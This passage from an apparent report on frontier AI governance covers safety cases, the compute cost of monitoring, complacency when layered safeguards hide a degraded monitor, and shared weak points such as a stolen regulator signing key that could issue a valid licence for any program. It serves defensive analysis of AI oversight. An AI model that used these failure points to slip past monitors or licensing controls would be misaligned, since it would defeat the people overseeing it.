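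In these accounts, the evidence comes from testing, security and monitoring, with no mention of formal proof. The people with a veto all work for the developer, so outside evaluators would still have to check the claims. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether they would be enough, but thought a full and genuine version would be far better than existing practice. By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

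### Cost, false confidence and shared parts

All these safeguards take money and time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its tighter security also caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI accepts that the new requirements slow its releases, but a company under less scrutiny might skip them. In the earlier example with 200 developers, if the extra cost raised the share who ignored the rules from 5% to 6%, the chance of at least one dangerous system outside the rules would rise from 63% to 70%. That increase could easily outweigh a small improvement in the safeguards of those who comply.

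Having several safeguards can also make people careless about each one. Suppose engineers trust the gate so much that they stop testing the monitor, and its miss rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The bound on failure rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, but nobody may notice because the gate still works normally. A safety case can make this worse if managers treat it as paperwork to finish before a launch. The remedy is to test each safeguard with the others switched off, for example by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor catches on its own.

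The shared trusted base is harder to deal with. Signed reports, expiring licences and chips that enforce rules are different safeguards, but they may all depend on the same secret keys and chip design. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue a valid licence for any program, and the regulator would receive no warning. Separate keys would limit the damage from a theft, and separate chip designs would limit the damage from a design flaw. But only a few companies make advanced AI chips. This narrow supply chain makes chips easier to count, but it also makes it difficult to build two independent safeguards from them.
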